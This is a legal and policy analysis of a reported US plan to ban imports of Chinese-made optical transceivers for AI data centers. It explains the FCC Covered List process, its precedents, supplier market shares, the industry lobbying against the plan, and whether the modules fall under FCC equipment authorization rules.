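# The Legal Basis for a US Ban on Chinese Data-Center Devices: Federal Powers and Precedents

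## The draft ban and the devices it targets

Several laws let US federal agencies keep foreign technology out of the country on national security grounds. The government has used them mostly against China, first targeting named telecom manufacturers such as Huawei and ZTE, and more recently whole product categories such as drones and routers. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, was drafting a similar ban on optical transceivers used in data centers. These plug-in modules turn electrical signals into light and back so that data can travel over fiber between machines. Chinese companies make most of the world's supply, and the American cloud companies building data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) buy a great deal of it.

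No such ban is in force. To impose one, officials would have to choose a law, make the finding it requires, define the product, stop it at the border, decide how to handle exemptions and modules already installed, and defend the result in court.

### Reported contents of the draft

All public information about the draft comes from anonymous sources. Four of them told Reuters that the FCC is writing a measure against imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers, according to an August 4 story carried in Aaj TV's *Trump administration plans ban on Chinese AI data center devices* (2026). They said officials hoped to publish the measure during 2026, and that it would take effect on publication. Officials want to prevent Chinese firms from stealing data, planting malware or interrupting service in American data centers. Three of the sources said the FCC would ban imports of all new transceiver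 models, whoever makes them, and then exempt many of the non-Chinese suppliers, a detail that matters a good deal for the law. The agency had already done roughly this with drones, routers, power inverters and robots. It took up data centers after the Commerce Department had shelved its own curb on Chinese data-center equipment.

Hendel and Desrochers (2026) gave a more cautious account in POLITICO's *Trump’s China crackdown could target AI data center gear*, relying on three industry officials who said the administration was still weighing the idea. Those officials thought transceivers could end up on the Covered List, the FCC's public list of communications equipment and services found to pose an unacceptable risk to US national security or the safety of US persons. The two sets of sources agree on the product and probably on the route, but differ on how far along the work is.

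No agency has published a draft, a notice or a security finding on transceivers, so outsiders cannot know what counts as a new model, what makes a manufacturer Chinese, or whether buyers would get a transition period. The market research firm TrendForce listed these unknowns in an analysis that I-Connect007 carried. Guesses about which manufacturers would count as Chinese already conflict. Cignal AI (2026), which tracks the optical components industry, read the Reuters story as hinting at a ban on named companies. That is hard to reconcile with the three sources who described a ban on every new model followed by exemptions. The difference matters because the largest Chinese supplier, Zhongji Innolight, has been adding factories in Southeast Asia and sells to non-Chinese customers under a separate brand, TeraHop.

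The latest report is from Reuters on November 18, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). Three people told Reuters that the measure was moving forward but stressed that the administration could still drop it. The FCC had published nothing on the measure by early December 2026.

### How an optical transceiver works

A data center is a building full of servers joined by network switches. Copper cable can carry traffic between them, but at the speeds AI clusters need, it works only over a few meters. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) describes clusters of tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) hitting a "copper wall" and moving to optical links between racks. Each end of an optical link needs a transceiver. *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for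 American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says that almost every switch port connects through a transceiver, that a typical AI data center has millions of them, and that a single cluster built on Nvidia's GB200 system uses nearly 18,500.

The module is about the size of a finger and slides into a slot on the front of the switch. A digital signal processor (DSP) inside the module cleans up and re-encodes the electrical signal from the switch, and a modulator imprints it on a laser beam that travels through the fiber. At the other end, a detector turns the light back into current, and a second DSP reconstructs the bits for the receiving machine. The industry names modules by speed, so an 800G module moves 800 gigabits per second and a 1.6T module moves twice that.

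The module has two parts that run software, the DSP and a small microcontroller. The microcontroller monitors temperature, voltage and laser power and sends the readings to the switch over a slow management connection. The switch can usually load new firmware (the software built into a device) over the same connection.

Much of the sophisticated hardware in a Chinese module comes from foreign suppliers. According to Counterpoint Research, Innolight and its main Chinese rival, Eoptolink, buy their DSPs from the American firms Broadcom and Marvell, and their lasers and optical chips from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. The Chinese companies design the module as a whole, align its optics very precisely, and assemble and test it. They would normally also write the microcontroller's firmware, which would worry a security official more than the laser would.

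### What an attacker could do

Of the harms that Reuters's sources listed, data theft is the hardest to carry out. All the traffic on a link passes through the module, but an 800G module handles about 100 gigabytes every second and, according to Cignal AI, cannot store or analyze any of it. The module also has no management connection to the outside world, and it is controlled by the switch, which is not Chinese. A malicious module would have to identify valuable data as it passed through, then hide it in ordinary traffic to get it past the operator's monitoring to an accomplice elsewhere. Many of the largest cloud companies also specify MACsec, a standard that encrypts traffic between neighboring devices. The switch usually encrypts the data before it reaches the module, which then receives only scrambled data. Some links may still be unencrypted, since not every company specifies MACsec.

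Malware would need a different path. The switch reads what the module reports about itself, so a hostile module could in principle send a malformed reply that exploits a bug in the switch's software. The attack would depend on a flaw specific to that product and would have to work through a narrow, slow channel. It would fall far short of the remote access that a compromised router would give.

Disruption is much easier to imagine. Firmware could switch off the laser or let errors increase on a preset date or after a certain number of hours. Such an attack would not need to send data out of the building, and encryption would not prevent it. Operators would notice quickly and could swap the modules if they had spares, but thousands failing in the same hour would leave many expensive processors idle. Cignal AI concludes that there is no genuine security risk. Its argument is strong on theft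 and fairly strong on malware, but it barely addresses this kind of sabotage.

There is little public evidence on the other side either. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Reuters that transceivers "definitely pose a risk", but the story does not explain how. In *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, Schuman (2026) found analysts and consultants who considered the concern valid but so far hypothetical, though they disagreed about how seriously to take it. Neither Reuters report mentions an actual attack through a transceiver, and no publicly documented case has come to light. Officials may have classified evidence, but they have not hinted at what it is.

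Some in the industry suspect that the real worry is dependence. Two network equipment vendors, speaking anonymously in Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*, guessed that the government wants to remove a chokepoint in critical infrastructure, which Beijing could exploit without hidden code by stopping shipments. Reuters reports a partly similar motive, saying that China hawks in the administration want to avoid a repeat of Huawei, whose equipment was so embedded in American networks that removing it was slow, costly and incomplete. Cignal AI calls the comparison spurious, noting that American networks only ever deployed about $150 million of Huawei equipment, while every one of the largest cloud companies uses the transceivers at issue. That wider use would make a ban far more painful than the Huawei one, but it also means that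 the dependence the hawks want to prevent largely exists already.

### Who makes the modules

Press coverage quotes Chinese market shares from 27% to two-thirds, often without explaining what the number measures. Most of the variation arises because some figures measure units while others measure revenue or factory capacity, and because some cover one company while others cover the whole Chinese industry. Caixin Global (2026) adds a figure for the fastest modules, which matter most for AI.

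| What the figure measures | Chinese makers together | Named suppliers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units supplied worldwide | nearly two-thirds | not broken down | Counterpoint Research |
| Revenue from data-center transceivers, 2025 | about 60% | Innolight 27%, Coherent 17%, Lumentum 6% | Counterpoint Research |
| Revenue from datacom optical components, first quarter of 2026 | about 60% | Innolight 34%, Eoptolink about 14% | Cignal AI |
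| Market for modules of 800G and faster | not given | Innolight and Eoptolink together over 60% | Caixin Global |
| Contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 estimate | about 56% | Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group together about 46% | TrendForce, in I-Connect007 |

Cignal AI's estimate of a 34% market share for Innolight is probably compatible with the 27% that Reuters took from Counterpoint, though Cignal AI presents its figure as a correction. Counterpoint's figure covers 2025, and in Cignal AI's data Innolight's share rose from 25% to 34% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Market revenue doubled over the same period to $7.7 billion, of which Innolight earned $2.6 billion.

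The Foundation for American Innovation found that the American firms Coherent and Lumentum have competitive technology but lack the scale to replace the Chinese vendors, according to the Reuters story in Aaj TV. The market researchers agree, for several reasons. Applied Optoelectronics, another American supplier, had $81 million of datacom component revenue in the first quarter of 2026, about 3% of Innolight's. Some of Coherent's factories are in China. Lumentum had left the module business and returned only recently, by buying Cloud Light. Counterpoint Research doubts that Western suppliers could absorb Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months.

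The main shortage is of assembly lines, test equipment and factories that customers have already approved. Cignal AI says most high-end lasers are made outside China, but one vendor cited by Fierce Network believed that most lasers come through China. This disagreement would matter if an FCC rule covered components. The same vendor said that nobody builds transceivers in volume in the United States, and that American-made equipment costs about 25% more, while customers expect a premium of 5 to 7%.

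Supply was tight before anyone mentioned a ban. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* cites an August 2026 report by the research firm LightCounting, which found that shortages were pushing cloud builders from two or three suppliers each to between five and seven. Buyers are already doing some of the diversifying that a ban would require, but testing and approving each new supplier takes time.

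Some of the direst forecasts assume a wider ban than the one reported. The vendor who told Fierce Network that construction would "effectively halt" assumed the loss of all Chinese supply. A ban on new models would leave current ones on sale, at least at first, and its effect would grow as new models replaced them. How fast that happens depends on what counts as a new model. If only a new speed generation counts, other suppliers would have some time, since Cignal AI expects modules of 3.2 terabits per second to enter production in 2028. But Cignal AI also notes that the 800G and 1.6T generations still have many revisions and cost reductions ahead of them. If each of those counts, the effect would come much sooner.

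### Lobbying and the threat of retaliation

The buyers have opposed the measure, mostly in private. On November 10, Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*, citing Reuters, reported that Microsoft had met the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, and that a trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, was also lobbying against the ban. Eight days later, according to AsiaOne, Reuters reported that Amazon, Google, Meta, the AI cloud company CoreWeave and the network equipment maker Cisco had joined Microsoft in a meeting with White House officials earlier in the year.

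Two people familiar with that meeting said the executives had warned that US firms could need up to a decade to comply. Nobody has published the reasoning behind this estimate, and the companies have a strong incentive to make it high. It is not absurd, however, because the equipment vendors in Fierce Network thought a rushed effort would take two to three years and moving the entire supply chain to the United States might take five to ten. A decade therefore looks like the upper end of the range for complete reshoring, which the reported draft would not require if it exempts suppliers in friendly countries.

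The companies also said China might retaliate by banning exports of indium phosphide. Manufacturers build the lasers inside high-speed transceivers on this semiconductor, so a cutoff would hurt the American firms that are supposed to replace Innolight. *Command of the Interconnect* (Amoah, Matisek and Bazilian, 2026) called the material a strategic chokepoint in May, before anyone reported the draft. China could restrict exports through its existing licensing system. According to *China’s InP export trickle leaves the AI optics bottleneck intact* (2026), an article on the trade site Borecraft, Beijing has required export licenses for indium phosphide since February 2025 and released about 4,000 wafers in late May 2026, the first batch of the year. But a full cutoff would hurt China too, because Innolight and Eoptolink buy lasers from the same American firms that would lose their supply.

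China's official threats have been general. In August its embassy in Washington promised "all necessary measures" against any action that materially harmed Chinese interests. In November it accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security and said China would keep defending its companies. The state-run press has instead argued that a ban would harm American interests. Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026) called the ban a potential "severe miscalculation", relying on Counterpoint's figures for the damage to US cloud companies.

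The lobbying raised doubts about the measure but did not stop it. Reuters partly attributed the renewed momentum to allegations linking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy. The allegations had no connection to transceivers, but they strengthened calls in Washington for a harder line on Chinese technology. A White House official would not discuss the draft, but credited recent FCC actions against foreign equipment with billions of dollars of investment in American manufacturing. That is an economic benefit, whereas the laws in question mostly concern security.

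### Four questions to put to each power

A federal agency can ban a product it considers dangerous only if Congress has given it that power by statute, and a court can set aside an order that goes beyond that power. Several statutes might support a ban on Chinese transceivers, and four questions show how they differ.

1. Who must make what finding? The Covered List rests on the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 (the Secure Networks Act). As the law firm alert Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains, the FCC adds products at the direction of a qualifying national security authority, and must carry out that authority's determination. Other statutes leave the finding to the president or the secretary of commerce. Given how thin the public evidence on transceivers is, a good deal turns on who has to be convinced, and of what.

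2. What conduct does the law bar? A statute may reach imports, sales, use, or only purchases by the government and its contractors. A rule about federal purchasing would not by itself stop Meta from filling a private data center with Innolight modules. A Covered List entry works indirectly: it denies new products the FCC approval that most electronic devices need before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States.

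3. How fast can officials use it? Some powers take effect as soon as an agency publishes a notice. Others require an investigation or a round of public comment first, which gives opponents months to organize and gives buyers time to stockpile.

4. What happens to equipment already in use? Data centers hold millions of these modules. Under the Covered List, devices that the FCC approved before a listing normally stay approved, and companies can go on importing and selling them, though any new variant needs fresh approval. A law that required removal would be a far larger undertaking, as the Huawei case showed.

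## How a product gets onto the FCC's Covered List

A transceiver ban would most likely use the Covered List, because the plan Reuters described copies how the FCC used the list for drones and routers. First, a body outside the FCC determines that a product is dangerous. The FCC then publishes an entry for it on the list. Section 2 of the Secure Networks Act (47 U.S.C. 1601) governs both steps.

### What section 2 requires

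Under subsection (b), the FCC must list communications equipment "if and only if" it passes two tests. One concerns risk: the equipment, as some entity produces or provides it, must pose an unacceptable risk to US national security or to the security and safety of US persons, and only determinations from outside the FCC can establish this. The other concerns capability. The equipment must be capable of at least one of the following:

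- (A) routing or redirecting users' data traffic, or permitting visibility into the user data or packets it handles;
- (B) causing the network of a provider of advanced communications service (roughly, broadband) to be disrupted remotely;
- (C) otherwise posing an unacceptable risk to national security or to the security and safety of US persons.

Subsection (c) names four sources whose determinations count:

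- an executive branch interagency body with appropriate national security expertise, such as the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which deals with supply-chain risks in government purchasing;
- the Commerce Department, acting under Executive Order 13873, the 2019 order behind its rules on foreign information technology;
- Congress, through section 889(f)(3) of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which names Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies and lets the Pentagon add firms tied to the Chinese government;
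- an "appropriate national security agency", which under U.S. Congress' *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019* means the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or either of two departments, Defense and Homeland Security.

The interagency body is the most flexible of these. Congress required only that it be "established in the executive branch", and set no minimum membership, procedure or standard of evidence. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2021), the order in which the FCC interpreted the statute, adopted in December 2020, gives standing committees as examples: the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, and Team Telecom, which advises the FCC on foreign participation in American telecommunications. For the recent product categories, the White House has instead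 convened a body itself. In its notices on drones, inverters and robots, the FCC does not list the body's members and says only that they included security agencies named in the Act.

### What counts as communications equipment

Only communications equipment and services can go on the List. Section 9 of the Act (47 U.S.C. 1608) defines these as anything "essential to the provision of advanced communications service", but Congress did not explain what makes equipment essential.

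The FCC's definition omits the word "essential." Under 47 CFR 1.50001, communications equipment is anything used in fixed and mobile networks that provide advanced communications service, if it includes or uses electronic components. A service counts as advanced if it reaches 200 kilobits per second in either direction, and an 800G transceiver runs at four million times that speed.

In the 2020 order, the FCC reasoned that any equipment in a broadband network that has electronic components can reasonably count as essential to it, and that a simple rule would be easier to follow. The rule includes optical switching equipment with electronic components. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, called the rule unduly broad. It argued that not every subcomponent is essential and asked for a test that considered which layer of the network the equipment served. The FCC replied that the capability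 test already narrows the List. This reply is not very persuasive, because the test excludes very little as the FCC reads it.

### Why the FCC cannot start the process or refuse to finish it

Under subsection (b), the FCC can list a product only on the basis of the outside determinations, and subsection (c) repeats this limit with the word "solely". If FCC engineers found a backdoor in an optical module, the agency could not list the module until one of the four sources had acted.

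The FCC reads the statute's words "shall place" as leaving it no discretion to disregard or modify a valid determination. It describes a listing as a "non-discretionary, ministerial act" and does not review the source's evidence or how open the source's procedure was. Huawei agreed in its comments that "shall" left no discretion. It also asked that manufacturers have a chance to respond before the FCC decided what their equipment could do, but the FCC refused.

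Under the regulation that implements section 2, reproduced by FindLaw, the FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau (the Bureau) "shall place" qualifying equipment on the List, so the commissioners do not need to vote.

Section 2 does not stop FCC staff from helping to write a transceiver measure, so the reports of an FCC draft are consistent with this process. But the FCC has nothing to publish until it receives a determination, and the White House can decide whether its interagency body sends one. Microsoft, Amazon and the other buyers took their objections to White House officials, who are the right people to lobby if the administration uses this route. The White House could also quietly drop the measure by withholding the determination.

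### The July 2026 listings, step by step

The most recent full example is the listing of foreign-produced power inverters, which convert direct current from sources such as solar panels for the grid, and advanced robotic devices. According to the notice from the FCC (2026), the White House convened an interagency body, on a date the notice does not give. On Monday, July 27, that body sent the FCC two National Security Determinations, one for each product. On Tuesday, July 28, the Bureau found that each was a "specific determination" under section 2, concluded that the FCC was "required to place" the equipment on the List, and published the new entries. It adopted the determinations' product definitions unchanged.

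The FCC listed earlier categories almost as fast. The drone determination is dated Sunday, December 21, 2025, and the Bureau listed drones the next day. Reed, in *FCC Adds Foreign-Made Routers to Covered List for National Security Reasons*, dates the router determination to Friday, March 20, 2026, and the Bureau listed routers the following Monday. These intervals don't include the time officials spent on the determinations beforehand.

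The public had no formal say in July until the entries were in force.

| Step | Who acts | Date for inverters and robots | Public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convene the interagency body | White House | not published | not required |
| Make the determinations and send them | Interagency body | July 27, 2026 | not required by section 2 |
| Add the entries and publish a notice | The Bureau | July 28, 2026 | none |
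| Reconsider or review a listing | FCC | only after listing | possible, as with drones |
| Write the List's definitions into FCC rules | FCC commissioners | separate rulemaking | required |

In 2020 the FCC expected the sources to hold their own comment periods unless they had a good reason not to, such as a genuine security concern. It said it would list the equipment either way. The FCC defended skipping its own comment period by arguing that comment serves no purpose when it has nothing to decide.

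The FCC also pointed out that companies would have 60 days to respond to a listing, because the Act's ban on spending federal subsidies on covered equipment starts 60 days after an entry appears. That was a fair answer in 2020, when the List mainly affected subsidies, but it is much weaker now. In November 2022 the FCC adopted rules against authorizing new covered equipment, as the Congressional Research Service's *New FCC Rules Ban Authorizations for Equipment Posing National Security Risks* (2023) explains. Under those rules, equipment cannot receive new approvals once it is on the List, so a transceiver maker could learn of the ban on the day it takes effect.

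The public has a limited opportunity to comment after a listing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Protecting against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), filed on March 23, opposes two requests that the FCC revisit the drone listing, which was then three months old. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats* (2026), a draft proposal released in July, invites comment on adding definitions such as "produced in a foreign country" to the agency's permanent rules. In September CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, responded to the proposal by attacking the whole approach. It estimated that the 2026 listings could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion with the proposed rules. Even if those estimates are right, they would not have blocked the listings, because section 2 does not require anyone to weigh costs.

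### What a transceiver determination would have to say

A determination on optical transceivers could follow the wording of the inverter determination. It would state that foreign-produced transceivers pose an unacceptable risk, whoever makes them, unless the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) or the Department of Homeland Security tells the FCC that a given module does not. That would fit the broad ban with exemptions that Reuters's sources described.

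Around that sentence, the drafters would need to cover each element of the statute. They need only one of the three capabilities.

| Element | What the determination would have to say | How hard to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified source | An interagency body with security expertise, or one of the named agencies, made the finding | Easy |
| Specific determination | The finding covers optical transceivers, with a definition and a place of production or a list of makers | Easy |
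| Unacceptable risk | Foreign-made modules expose the country to supply cutoffs, sabotage or spying | Easy to assert, harder to support |
| Communications equipment | Broadband networks use the modules and cannot run without them | Moderate; hardest for modules built only for AI clusters |
| Capability A | A module can route traffic or expose the data passing through it | Hard |
| Capability B | A module can let someone remotely disrupt a broadband provider's network | Hard |
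| Capability C | The modules otherwise pose an unacceptable risk | Easy on the FCC's reading |

The requirement that a determination be "specific" is easy to meet. Huawei argued that general concern about a manufacturer or a type of equipment should not count. The FCC answered that a determination is specific enough if the agency can turn it into an entry on the list, even if it covers a broad class of equipment. A finding about "optical transceivers" would easily qualify, but one about "risky Chinese components" probably would not.

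The earlier determinations suggest that the administration requires little public evidence of risk. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) reproduces the drone determination in full. The evidence consists largely of executive orders, government security guidance and press reports on the use of drones in Ukraine, in Gaza and by drug cartels. The determination argues that foreign laws can compel companies to hand over data or alter a drone's behavior through software updates, but it describes no case in which a foreign manufacturer used its drones against American customers. The lack of a documented attack through a transceiver would therefore not stop a listing, though it could matter in court.

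The same documents treat reliance on foreign suppliers as a security risk in itself. The first risk listed in the inverter determination, ahead of any cyberattack, is a supply-chain vulnerability that could disrupt "U.S. economic security". The drone determination states that drones and their critical components must be made in the United States. For transceivers, this is the administration's strongest argument, because China's share of production is documented, whereas data theft through a module is technically far-fetched.

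It is less clear whether a data-center transceiver is communications equipment. A module that links two racks of processors carries an AI cluster's internal traffic, and no household's broadband depends on that link. But under the FCC's definition, the test is whether broadband networks use that type of equipment and whether it contains electronics. Transceivers contain electronics, and broadband carriers plug optical modules into their switches and routers. The drafters would do well to cite that use and to avoid defining the product by its use in AI data centers. The administration has already gone further with its entries for power inverters and robots, since the FCC's July notice did not explain how either is essential to broadband. If those entries are lawful, a transceiver entry almost certainly meets this element. If a court read "essential" strictly, the inverter entry would be more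 vulnerable than a transceiver entry.

Capabilities A and B sound as though Congress wrote them for network equipment, but a transceiver does not fit either well. The switch, not the transceiver, routes traffic. An official could say that a transceiver permits visibility into the data passing through it, but it cannot normally inspect that data, even when the data is unencrypted. The FCC counts anything equipment can currently do, even if nobody normally uses it that way, but excludes what it might do after modification. The FCC did not address whether installing malicious firmware would be a modification, which is the crucial question for transceivers.

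Capability B raises two problems. A timer hidden in the firmware could shut down thousands of modules, but it is doubtful that this counts as "remotely" disrupting a network when no one outside sends a command. The network must also belong to a provider of advanced communications service, which the Act defines as one that provides it to US customers. A private AI cluster's network does not obviously qualify, even if its owner sells internet access elsewhere.

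This leaves capability C, which repeats the risk test almost word for word. The FCC has said it doubts that equipment could fail C if an outside source has found it unacceptably risky. Huawei objected that this makes A and B pointless. The FCC replied that A and B still help to sort equipment when a determination covers a broad class. Huawei has the stronger argument for product categories, because if the interagency body finds that transceivers as a class pose an unacceptable risk, every transceiver arguably passes C and the FCC never has to consider A or B.

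A footnote to the List, however, appears to limit entries that identify equipment by category to equipment capable of the functions in A, B or C. A manufacturer could ask the FCC for a declaratory ruling that its module falls outside the entry, for instance because the module cannot receive new firmware. The request would probably fail, given the agency's view of C. A cautious drafter would still include technical evidence of sabotage or interception, so that the entry did not depend on C alone.

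### From five companies to whole product categories

The FCC published the first List on March 12, 2021, one year after the Act became law. It named the Chinese equipment makers Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Congress had already named all five in section 889, so no agency needed to make a new finding. The Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua entries applied only to certain security-related uses, such as guarding government buildings or critical infrastructure.

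Over the next three years the FCC mainly added companies' services and software to the List. In March 2022 it listed products from the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky and services from the US arms of China Mobile and China Telecom. In September it added services from China Unicom's US arm and from Pacific Networks and its subsidiary ComNet. It added a second Kaspersky entry in July 2024, after a Commerce Department ruling. All of these listings were producer-based, meaning they identified equipment or services by the company behind them.

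The change came with drones on December 22, 2025. Congress had ordered a national security agency to decide within a year whether equipment from two Chinese drone makers, DJI and Autel, posed an unacceptable risk. If no agency decided by December 23, the FCC had to list the equipment anyway. The interagency body acted just before the deadline, and its finding covered drones and critical components from every foreign country as well as the equipment in Congress's order. The FCC accepted the finding as meeting that order because several national security agencies had concurred in it.

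The drone entry was the first place-of-production listing, which covers a type of product based on where it is made, regardless of who makes it. Routers followed in March 2026, and inverters and robots in July. Morrison Foerster notes that, on their face, these bans treat all foreign countries alike, although observers widely understand them to target China. The FCC also still adds entries of the older kind, which name individual companies. On July 7, three weeks before the inverter listing, it added Digitalsystem Technology's international telecommunications services.

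According to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026), the administration appears to be using the List in place of the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules for some risks. Speed is an obvious attraction. *Tip of the Spear*, a Holland & Knight alert by Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026), calls the mechanism "brutally fast, flexible and hard to judicially unwind". The transceiver draft, which followed a shelved Commerce plan, fits this pattern.

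### How an entry comes off

The FCC cannot add or remove an entry on its own judgment. Under subsection (d), it must monitor the determinations behind the List and remove equipment when a source reverses its determination, unless another qualifying determination still supports the entry. For example, if both the interagency body and the Department of Homeland Security had made findings against transceivers, the entry would remain if only one of them reversed its finding. The statute sets no expiry date and requires no periodic review of old findings. In its 2020 order the FCC told companies that wanted a determination reversed or narrowed to petition the body that made it.

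A new determination can also remove part of a category from the List. In August 2026 the FCC (2026) reported that the Department of War had made such a determination for foreign-produced inverters eligible for the section 45X tax credit, a federal incentive for domestic manufacturing. The department reasoned that Congress and the president had decided to treat these inverters as domestic products by making them eligible for the credit. It concluded that they did not count as "foreign-produced", did not pose the risks the interagency body had found a few weeks earlier, in July, and should come off the List. Cloud companies that failed to stop a transceiver listing could seek a similar exclusion, but they would have to ask the Department of War or another qualifying body, since the FCC could not grant one on its own.

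## How a listing becomes an import ban, and whether it reaches optical transceivers

A Covered List entry denies new products the FCC's approval, known as equipment authorization, but does not itself stop shipments at a port. Because the authorization system exists to prevent radio interference, it is poorly suited to optical transceivers, which send data as light through glass fiber.

### From the List to the border

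Section 302 of the Communications Act lets the FCC regulate devices that emit enough radio frequency energy to interfere with radio communications, and forbids people to import, sell or use devices that break those regulations. The FCC's definition of a radio frequency device appears in *Marketing of Radio-frequency Devices* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It covers any device that can emit radio frequency energy "by radiation, conduction, or other means", and any part that does so in use. Most circuits emit a little of this energy, and Inside Global Tech's *FCC Bans Untrustworthy Communications Equipment from the U.S. Market* (2022), a post on a law firm's blog, concluded that the term effectively means all electronic devices.

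In June 2021 the FCC proposed to withhold authorization from anything on the Covered List. Congress endorsed the proposal that November in the Secure Equipment Act, which identified the FCC's proceeding by docket number and gave the agency a year to finish it. The FCC adopted its order on November 11, 2022, finding that it already had the necessary authority and that the Act confirmed this. It also froze pending applications from the listed manufacturers until the new rules took effect. An appeals court later set aside only the order's definition of critical infrastructure.

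Five rules now link the List to import controls. The first two are in eCFR's *Equipment Authorization Procedures*, and the customs reference site CustomsMobile reproduces the import rules.

- Section 2.903 bars authorization of any equipment on the Covered List, including equipment that would otherwise need no authorization.
- Section 2.911 requires anyone applying for certification, the stricter form of authorization, to sign a statement that the equipment is not covered. If the List changes before approval, the applicant must sign again.
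- Section 2.803 forbids marketing a device without a valid authorization. Marketing includes importing a device in order to sell or lease it.
- Section 2.805 forbids operating an unauthorized device, with narrow exceptions for experiments, tests and demonstrations.
- Section 2.1204 forbids importing a device unless it meets one of eleven conditions. The main one is a valid authorization that the FCC has not since restricted.

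The FCC used that last power in July 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban Expanded by FCC* reports that the agency stopped imports and sales of some covered equipment it had approved before the 2022 rules, but let owners keep using what they had.

If the Bureau listed transceivers, these existing rules would apply to new models at once. The FCC's newly tightened authorization rules govern what happens to equipment on the List, and a transceiver ban would come as a new entry, which officials were still working on in November. Data-center companies therefore had little reason for their relief in September, when *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026) relayed a South China Morning Post story that the tightened rules did not include optical transceivers.

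### Certification and self-declaration

A company can get authorization in two ways. Under certification, an outside body reviews the device. Under a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC), the responsible company makes the decision itself.

| | Certification | SDoC |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A certification body that the FCC recognizes | The responsible company, which must be in the United States; for imports, normally the importer |
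| What the company files | An application with test data, diagrams, photographs and the statement that the equipment is not covered | Nothing, unless the FCC asks |
| What record exists | A dated grant on the FCC's website, under an FCC ID | The company's own file, and a compliance statement supplied with the product |
| Who cannot use it | Anyone seeking approval for covered equipment | The same, plus any company the List names as a producer of covered equipment |

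In both cases the technical test is about interference. For digital equipment, eCFR's *Radiated emission limits* caps the strength of stray radio noise at a set distance. A laboratory can complete that test without learning who wrote a device's firmware or what the firmware does. Since 2025, however, the FCC has barred SDoC testing at facilities owned or controlled by a "prohibited entity", a term that covers companies on several government lists, including the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

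If the List named Innolight, the company would lose access to SDoC for all its products (last row of the table) and would have to certify even those the ban did not cover. Under a place-of-production listing, which names no company, a manufacturer could still decide for itself that its transceiver was American-made and declare conformity without filing anything.

As the FCC describes it, the Secure Equipment Act forbids the agency to grant applications for covered equipment. SDoC involves no application or grant, so a ban on SDoC devices depends more on the FCC's own rules and on section 302, which concerns interference. A transceiver maker could challenge the ban in court on this ground. The FCC's best reply is that Congress was endorsing a proposal to deny authorization to all covered equipment under any procedure.

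### Does a transceiver need authorization?

The laser light in an optical transceiver is not radio frequency energy under the FCC's rules. Section 15.3, in eCFR's *Definitions*, sets the upper limit of radio frequency energy at 3 million megahertz, or 3 terahertz. A typical data-center laser has a wavelength of 1,310 nanometers, which is a frequency of about 229 terahertz.

The electronics do count. An "unintentional radiator" is a device that generates radio frequency energy for internal use, or sends it along connecting wiring, but is not meant to broadcast it. A "digital device" is an unintentional radiator that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second. An 800G module easily meets both definitions, because its DSP processes tens of billions of symbols a second on each lane and exchanges electrical signals with the switch at similar rates. A module sold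 only to businesses would be a Class A digital device, the category for commercial equipment.

The eCFR's *Equipment authorization of unintentional radiators* requires either SDoC or certification for Class A devices and their peripherals before anyone markets them. Companies can choose, and SDoC is less work. The special exemptions for digital devices do not cover optical transceivers. In FindLaw's copy of the rules, they include test equipment, household appliances and devices that use no more than 6 nanowatts, while an 800G module uses roughly 15 watts.

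A manufacturer's best argument is that a module is just part of a switch. The FCC exempts "subassemblies" from its technical standards unless a company markets them as part of a system. Subassemblies include devices enclosed solely within a larger device's housing. But the exemption doesn't cover peripherals, which section 15.3 defines as input/output units that exchange data with a digital device's central processor. The definition includes internal devices that connect the larger device to outside equipment "by wire or cable".

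That comes close to describing an optical transceiver if fiber counts as cable, as it does in ordinary speech. A manufacturer could answer that a rule about interference has no reason to include glass fiber, which cannot act as an antenna the way copper cable can. It could also argue that a module exchanges most of its data with a switching chip, not a central processor. Both points have some force, but a module slides into an opening on the front of the switch and usually sticks out, so it is hard to describe as "enclosed solely within" the housing. The definitions do not mention optical modules, so the FCC could decide either way.

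Company paperwork mostly treats the module as a regulated device. A manual from ADTRAN, a network equipment maker, has a separate statement of compliance with Part 15, the section of the rules on unintentional radiators, for one of its SFP modules (an older, slower pluggable format). An Aruba transceiver manual on manualedistruzioni.it has a similar notice for a Class A digital device. A declaration on Global Sources, a trade marketplace, lists Part 15 as the test standard for about a dozen SFP models from a manufacturer in Huizhou, China. The transceiver seller ATGBICS puts its modules in Class B, the stricter category for home equipment.

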